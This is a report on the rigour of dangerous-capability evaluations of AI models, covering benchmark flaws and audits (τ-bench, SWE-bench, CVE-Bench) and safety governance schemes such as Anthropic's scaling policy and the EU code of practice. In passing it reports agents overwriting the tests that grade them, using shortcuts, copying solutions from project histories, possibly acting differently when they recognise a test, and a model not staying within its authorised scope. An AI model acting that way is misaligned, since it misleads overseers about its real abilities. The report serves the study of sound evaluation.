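Both reviews found that statistics were a common weakness. This matters if a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one because their scores are similar. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared up to 20 leading models on each of ten leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of three simple checks. A model failed if its lead was small relative to the variation between tasks, if it won on 60% of the tasks or fewer, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the ranking. Developers could run these checks on results they already have.

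### Testing agents

Many recent evaluations test agents, which are AI models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. Grading an agent is harder than marking a multiple-choice answer, because the grader has to judge code, an edited website or a changed database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for such tests. The checklist is based on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, published reports of flaws, and the researchers' own experience of building benchmarks.

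The checklist has three parts. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The builder should therefore keep the answers out of the agent's reach, clear leftover data between tasks, and investigate odd results in pilot runs. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader marks a task as successful if and only if the agent succeeded. Its items depend on the grading method. For instance, a grader that searches for the right answer within a longer reply must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. The third part covers reporting, including the effect of any flaws the builder could not remove.

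Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, is a good example of how a flaw shifts a score. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should recognise this and refuse. But the grader checks only whether the booking records stayed the same, so an agent that returns an empty answer passes. Such an agent scores 38%, more than the 35% that an agent based on GPT-4o achieved.

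If an agent passes a fraction r of the impossible tasks and a fraction q of the possible ones, its score is 0.38r + 0.62q. An agent that can do 30% of the possible tasks and returns an empty answer to everything else scores 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.30, or about 57%, nearly double its real success rate on tasks that require action. The GPT-4o agent's 35% is equally hard to interpret, because it could have completed anywhere from none of the possible tasks to 56% of them, depending on how many impossible tasks it passed. Reporting the two groups separately, alongside the score of an agent that does nothing, would have revealed the problem with almost no extra work.

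The other flaws that Zhu and colleagues measured pushed scores in both directions.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The grader varies the values of its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory | Overstates correctness by about 31 percentage points |
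| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra content, and an AI judge accepts some empty answers | Overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 problems | Understates one agent's performance by 28 percentage points |

Flaws that lower scores, like the one in OSWorld, are more worrying for a claim that a model is safe, because they can hide a dangerous ability. Flaws that inflate scores make a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead a developer to add safeguards it does not need.

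The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which agents attack web applications with real vulnerabilities. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking whether the command had run, so agents could pass by inserting it anywhere. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5%. In another kind of attack, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could reach the target server by a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by 10%. Zhu had led CVE-Bench's development, so the benchmark's builders had missed these flaws until they used the checklist.

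Zhu and colleagues concede that the checklist may be incomplete, since they based it on existing benchmarks and the flaws already found in them. A benchmark can also contain a shortcut that no agent has used yet. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes 24 tasks with such shortcuts in the AutoLab benchmark, and several agents completed some of these tasks without using the shortcuts. The paper argues that agents cannot be relied on to keep ignoring a shortcut, and calls for a new audit whenever the scoring rule or the software around the test changes.

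Some builders now assess their own benchmarks against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist's three parts to a new benchmark of AI research and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer list, adds controls for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could produce a misleading result even if the questions and the grader are sound.

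### Uplift trials and human baselines

The checklists by Bean, Reuel and Zhu are for benchmarks, so they leave out uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues' *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (RAND, 2025) covers both and groups its suggestions by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation. It draws on established practice in statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields. The intended readers include companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are subject to the EU AI Act's evaluation requirements.

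The RAND suggestions aim to improve reproducibility and two further kinds of validity, internal and external. A trial has internal validity if its result is correct for the people and conditions it studied, and external validity if the result also holds in other settings. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used random assignment, which strengthened its internal validity, but its external validity depends on how closely the tasks resemble the work of making a dangerous virus.

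Wei and colleagues wrote a separate checklist for human baselines. Comparisons between human and model scores are easy to distort because people and models rarely take a test under the same conditions. People may have less time, fewer attempts or no internet access. Under STREAM, developers should therefore disclose any differences between the two tests, and give a reason if they summarise human and model scores differently.

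Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on which summary of the experts' performance it is compared with. On OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a model that scored 48% would beat the experts' median of 42% but not their consensus score of 54%. A sound test would fix the measure, the participants and the conditions before anyone saw the model's score.

### The audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI knew in 2024 that many SWE-bench items were unfair, and hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them. Three developers judged each item separately, mainly on whether the problem description was clear enough and whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed an item if any of the three reported a serious problem. This rule eliminated 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original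 to 33.2% on the new version.

The new benchmark became an industry standard, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limits or to flaws in the problems. It selected 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

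OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name was not in the problem description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features not included in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

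OpenAI deliberately chose hard problems, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If those were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that were too lenient, because it examined problems that a model had failed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

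OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not specify, and the model's chain of thought (the text it generates while working on a problem) showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. All three reproduced the official solution or specific details of the description for some problems.

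Contamination raises scores and unfair tests lower them, so nobody could tell how far a score was from a model's real ability. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the non-profit also adopted the newer benchmark.

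Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the total). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The true share could be higher, because the tasks that the filter passed did not get this closer review.

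Some tests were again too strict, and some descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests were too weak to reject an unfinished solution. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

By then, the best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If only 531 tasks were sound, the more generous of OpenAI's two counts, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes and cheating could explain others, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

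OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures. But a participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The participant reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

In 2024, three reviewers screened each SWE-bench item using the right questions about descriptions and hidden tests, but at least 82 flawed problems still got through. Later auditors had the advantage of studying failures by much stronger models. Contamination, unlike these flaws, can arise after release, when a benchmark leaks into training data. OpenAI warned of this when it released SWE-bench Verified, but continued to report scores on it for another 18 months. Answers on a conduct checklist therefore need to be dated and rechecked as models improve.

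### Who can answer the questions

Anyone with enough skill can check a public benchmark's questions and scoring code, as the LessWrong audit shows. If a developer keeps a dangerous-capability test private, only the developer and the people it gives access to can check even basic items, such as whether the answer key is correct. Other checklist items require access to the model or to the records of each run.

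| Question | What the checker needs | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the questions and scoring match the claimed ability? | The questions, answer key and scoring code | Anyone, if the test is public |
| Did the model see the questions in training? | The training data | The developer |
| Did the agent use a shortcut? | Full records of its runs | Whoever ran the test |
| Would the model score higher without safeguards or after fine-tuning? | A version without safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it | The developer, or an outside evaluator with special access |
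| Did people and models face the same conditions? | The instructions and data from the human baseline | Whoever ran the baseline |

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model saw a benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench by questioning models from Anthropic and Google, without access to either company's training data. But a model may have seen the test even if such questioning turns up nothing, so a claim that a benchmark is uncontaminated depends mostly on the developer.

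Elicitation requires the most cooperation from developers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI institute asks developers to let outside evaluators switch safeguards off and fine-tune the model, give them enough time for testing, and hold regular discussions between them and the staff who know the model best. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warns that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access and expects stricter security to add to them.

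## What turns a checklist into a gate

A developer can fail a checklist and publish its safety claim anyway. To turn the checklist into a gate, someone has to decide when it applies, who answers the questions, who verifies the answers, and what happens after a failure. A developer in a hurry can skip the checklist if nobody has decided when it applies. Developers also have little reason to answer carefully if a failure changes nothing. Samadi (2026) similarly notes in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that a threshold with no consequence attached only describes a model.

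Existing and proposed gates for AI safety claims differ most in who verifies the answers and in what a failure costs the developer.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, relies on Risk Reports. In these reports, the company presents the evidence about its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

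Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" in both cases.

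Anthropic's own experts write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help govern the company. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

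A Risk Report must have outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust makes that judgement. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers.

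Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a report with almost no redactions. But they receive it at about the same time as the board, normally after the chief executive has approved it, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants their judgement to carry weight with the public and its own employees, but the policy sets no other consequence for a negative review.

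### A threshold that is hard to apply

The threshold for automated AI research takes a lot of judgement to apply. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would have seen without significant help from AI, and find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

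Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9²). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic has revised its definition of this threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. That month, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold in the old policy, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. It conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

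In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this view on November 5, more than two months after Anthropic published the report in August.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based its decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on current models. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both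 statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

The rule on outside review, however, applies to reports that cover highly capable models. The July wording is unclear about whether a review is required if Anthropic has met the threshold but has not classified any particular model as crossing it.

### What outside reviewers can publish

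METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

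METR's conclusions therefore work like an attestation under STREAM, with readers relying on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. This requires considerable trust because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

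Anthropic has since agreed to a closer arrangement with METR, in which six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can demand redactions in a few predefined categories. It is also talking to other evaluators and plans to sort them into three levels. Evaluators at some levels will need its permission to publish. Readers told that an outside group "reviewed" a model will need to know the group's level.

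### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to attach a stronger consequence to a failed check. The October 2024 update kept the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, or one that had crossed them if the required safeguards were in place. It already gave the company some flexibility when it could not introduce those safeguards immediately, but required it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

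Version 3 replaced this commitment with narrower ones that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay if necessary.

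If neither situation applies, Anthropic does not have to stop after a poor result. Anthropic argues that a developer that paused alone would let the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and would lose its ability to do safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it chooses.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It values the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

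Anthropic's argument is a reason not to pause alone, but it isn't a reason to deny outside reviewers a formal say over smaller consequences, such as the wording of a claim. Anthropic could let a reviewer require it to replace "below the threshold" with "we could not determine whether the model is below the threshold" without falling behind competitors.

Anthropic wrote its own evaluation policy, applied it and judged its own failures to follow it. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk to be minimal in every case. It began tracking the gaps in elicitation, but it also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. Both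 changes had reasonable arguments behind them, since rushed tests are often worse and nobody could measure the margin with confidence, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to them.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more direct rule. As Samadi summarises the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the higher Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the company's leaders decide. Outside evaluation is optional. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

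For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and the reasoning behind its decision. Samadi scored this promise from 0 to 4 on several features. It received 3 for scope, partly because OpenAI decides internally what counts as a major deployment. It received 2 for capability evidence, because OpenAI commits to disclosing evaluations but the promise itself gives no detail on methods or elicitation. Samadi's scores measure how well a document supports a claim, and he recommends reporting confidence in the underlying evidence separately.

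In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A gate is supposed to let a developer's own evaluations stop a release, as they did here.

The rule OpenAI applied is less clear. The framework's three categories from April 2025 cover what a model can do, not whether it tends to stay within an authorised scope. OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for this behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the model would have had to be, whether OpenAI set the standard before running the tests, or whether it would stop another model with the same results.

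Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic is delaying its new models by six weeks and plans to keep doing so until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the decision was not a response to any incident. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress, which leaves the company to decide what progress is enough.

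### The EU model report

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) involves a regulator. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.

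A developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the European market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The report goes to the regulator, so it can include details that the developer would remove from a public system card.

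The developer has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin it used and how it decided to proceed. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which is close to the falsification condition in STREAM. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

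Signatories commit not to proceed if they judge the risks unacceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the developer still makes the initial decision. Under the Act, the European Commission can request information, evaluate the model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. These consequences are much more serious than a critical review, but they come after release and depend on the regulator noticing a weak argument.

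### Frontier AI Auditing

A company's safety report is not independent evidence, even if a regulator can read it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with secure access to non-public information should verify developers' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The auditors would examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They could choose their own tests rather than only confirm the company's results.

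The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of highly capable models. They recommend Level 2, which gives auditors deeper access, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

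An audit would state the assumptions behind its findings, and a finding would expire automatically once an important assumption no longer held. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews. None of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored had such an expiry condition.

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees public companies' accountants. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and companies could not shop around for lenient ones. Some of the more than 40 authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit if audits became common.

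The proposal describes verification in much more detail than what happens when a developer fails it. An auditor would publish its conclusions but could not stop a release. Governments could require audits when they buy AI systems, and insurers or investors might ask for them too, so a developer could lose business over a bad result. Until these groups make audits a condition of doing business, a developer could refuse one or carry on after a poor result.

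### Narrowing claims that nobody can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a gate for safety claims in research papers. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to add five questions to the checklist its authors already complete. The first asks whether the paper makes a safety claim about a highly capable model. If it does, the authors would have to fill in a claim inventory.

The inventory lists every safety claim separately, with its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it and the main sources of uncertainty. For the scope, authors must specify which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in real use, and which other components were present, such as filters or human reviewers. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. It makes eight numbered claims, such as "Models are unlikely to have strong covert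 capabilities", and separately discusses four ways the assessment could be wrong.

The authors then assign each claim to one of three tiers, depending on who can inspect the evidence.

| Tier | Who can inspect the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public sees a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
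| Restricted | Nobody outside the organisation | Background information only |

If nobody outside the developer can review the evidence for a claim, the developer must narrow the claim. It may still report what it found, but it cannot use the finding to argue that a model is below a threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that it is ready for release. This applies even when the developer has good reasons to withhold the evidence, as it may with a biological weapons test.

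Reviewers can challenge the authors' choice of tier, and they ask for a revision if the justification is inadequate. If the authors refuse to revise, the conference publishes the paper with a label that marks the claim as restricted. The conference rejects the paper if the authors requested confidential review in bad faith.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of confidential review. In it, researchers claim in a paper that a model stays below a company's threshold for help with CBRN weapons, based on tests with 2,400 secret prompts. The review panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but notes that the automated grader disagreed with human graders about 8% of the time and that nobody tested the model as an agent or checked whether it recognised the test. The panel asks the researchers to state these limits in the paper.

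This is a fairly lenient result. The missing agent tests might have revealed a dangerous ability, yet the paper's title still says that training reduced the model's uplift "Below Critical Capability Threshold". A stricter panel would also have required the authors to change the title, because many readers will read only that.

The researchers answer five objections to their proposal. The most obvious is that publishing dangerous tests would be unsafe, but the controlled tier allows confidential review, which medical ethics boards already do with patient data. Another is that results may not carry over from a test to real use, and they reply that a scope statement at least makes this uncertainty visible. They address concerns about company influence on the panel and leaked secrets with fixed terms, logs of who opened which files, and a rule that members must step aside if they have worked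 with the authors in the past five years.

Their other two replies are weaker. Critics might say that AI companies do not need the conference's approval, or that strict rules would drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that it is informative when a company cannot satisfy even confidential review. Both points may be true, but a developer can still put the same claim in a system card, where the conference has no authority. The first confidential panels would handle at most five papers a year, taking an estimated 200 to 300 hours of work in total.

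The five gates compare as follows.

| Gate | When it applies | Who answers | Who verifies | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable or riskier models | Anthropic's experts | Company leaders; outsiders in some cases | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | When a model may reach High or Critical | OpenAI's staff | Safety Advisory Group; outsiders optional | No deployment without safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient |
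| EU model report | When a model with systemic risk enters the EU market | The developer | AI Office, and outside evaluators with exceptions | Possible fines, restrictions or recall after release |
| Frontier AI Auditing (proposed) | Periodically, and after major releases or incidents | The company, which opens its records | Accredited auditors | A critical audit report; possible loss of customers or insurance |
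| Claim inventory (proposed) | When a conference paper makes a safety claim | The paper's authors | Reviewers or a confidential panel | Revision, a narrower claim or rejection |

### A worked example: 20 right out of 50

A gate also needs an exact rule for passing. Suppose a developer decides beforehand that a score below the experts' 45% on a set of 50 laboratory questions would rule out expert-level ability. Its model then answers 20 correctly, or 40%.

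With only 50 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 40% runs from roughly 26% to 54% (40% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50)). The claim passes a gate that compares the raw score with the 45% threshold, but fails one that uses the upper bound, because 54% is above the threshold.

The choice between these rules makes a large difference. On a test of 50 questions, a model passes the raw-score gate with 22 or fewer correct answers and the upper-bound gate with 16 or fewer. If the model has the same independent chance of answering each question correctly, the probabilities of passing are as follows.

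| Model's true success rate | Passes on the raw score | Passes on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 68% |
| 40% | 77% | 16% |
| 45% (equal to the experts) | 50% | 4% |
| 50% | 24% | 1% |

A model with a true rate of 50%, better than the experts, would pass the raw-score gate about a quarter of the time. The upper-bound gate would almost always stop it, but would also stop a model with a true rate of 40% five times out of six. A developer could reduce these false alarms with a longer test. With a score of 40%, the test would need about 370 questions to bring the upper bound below 45%.

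The developer should also choose the formula in advance. For a model with 16 correct answers, the formula above gives an upper bound of 44.9%, which passes. The Wilson method, a common alternative that works better for small samples, gives 45.8%, which fails.

Requiring an interval would not alone prevent overclaiming. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose five questions, one of which is whether authors report the uncertainty of every numerical safety claim. A developer could answer yes, print the interval from 26% to 54%, and still conclude that "the model performs below expert level, which rules out expert-level help".

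To pass the stricter gate, the developer would have to reword the conclusion, for example to "The model answered 20 of 50 questions correctly (40%, 95% interval 26% to 54%), compared with 45% for the experts. This test does not rule out expert-level ability." The developer could then run a longer test, look for other evidence or add safeguards as if the model had the ability, but it could not cite this test as a reason for placing the model below the threshold.

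Even the upper bound accounts only for the choice of questions. The experts' 45% is also uncertain, especially if only a few people took the test. If testers used poor prompts on a model that could have scored 60%, a longer test would only narrow the interval around a score that is too low.

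## How far published AI reports meet the checklists

The most direct evidence on whether AI developers meet a checklist comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published by Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti in October 2025. It uses STREAM to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM.

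### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests to allow a comparison. The results therefore probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry.

For most tests, two of the three researchers separately compared the report with each criterion, noted the passages that supported their judgement and chose a grade. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Because time was short, only one researcher initially assessed the Gemini report. The researchers sent their conclusions to the companies' safety teams, invited objections and considered them before finalising the grades. The paper does not report how often the graders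 agreed before they met, and the researchers concede that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partially, and seven were not met by any. A report combining the best passage on each item from these three reports would score 12 points out of 23 (8 × 1 + 8 × 0.5), or 52%, far short of the full marks STREAM requires.

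The reporting on individual tests was less complete than this composite.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test, a set of laboratory benchmarks | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests, on virology and on knowledge related to weapons | 5 of 19 (26%) |

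These figures count a partly met criterion the same as a fully met one, so they are higher than STREAM's own scores would be. The total of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA is also odd, since under STREAM's rules 23 criteria apply to an open-ended test with a human baseline. With 23 as the denominator, OpenAI's best result would be 48%, the same as Anthropic's.

The developers often omitted different information from their reports. For example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind published confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two published human scores but no confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report by adding the information it lacked, as published by the others.

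Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, which had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. They took the scores from papers that Google DeepMind could have cited. Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts had taken a harder version of that test, but adding the expert scores still made the chart much more worrying.

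### The virology test in two formats

A missing detail about method can also change what a score seems to show. OpenAI's virology troubleshooting test was a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader would reasonably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later used this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

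| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio's tests) | 35% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its saturation point, where better models stop scoring higher. That would put the practical ceiling well below 100%, which they do not demonstrate. OpenAI also used an early version of the test, so the questions differed slightly as well as the format. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole 9-percentage-point gap in the harder format. If that version had about as many questions as OpenAI's 350, the 95% margin on a difference between two such scores would be roughly 7 percentage points.

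SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between models, as it did when it clearly explained its changes to ProtocolQA. The virology test was one of four tests OpenAI used to judge o3, so the tie did not decide the outcome. The tie would have mattered much more if a developer were arguing that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than the last one.

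### What none of the three reports included

The most important of the seven unmet criteria concern sample questions, full details of elicitation and falsification conditions.

The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one such test, its 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them. Readers cannot tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a high-level summary was enough to pass. One question with the dangerous parts removed would have helped, and OpenAI had published redacted questions in an earlier study. Reed and colleagues recognise that developers may worry about leaking test material into training data, but publishing one question is much less risky than publishing the full set.

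Developers may have withheld elicitation details because the details could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues recommend attestation for such details, but none of the three reports used attestation to meet the criterion.

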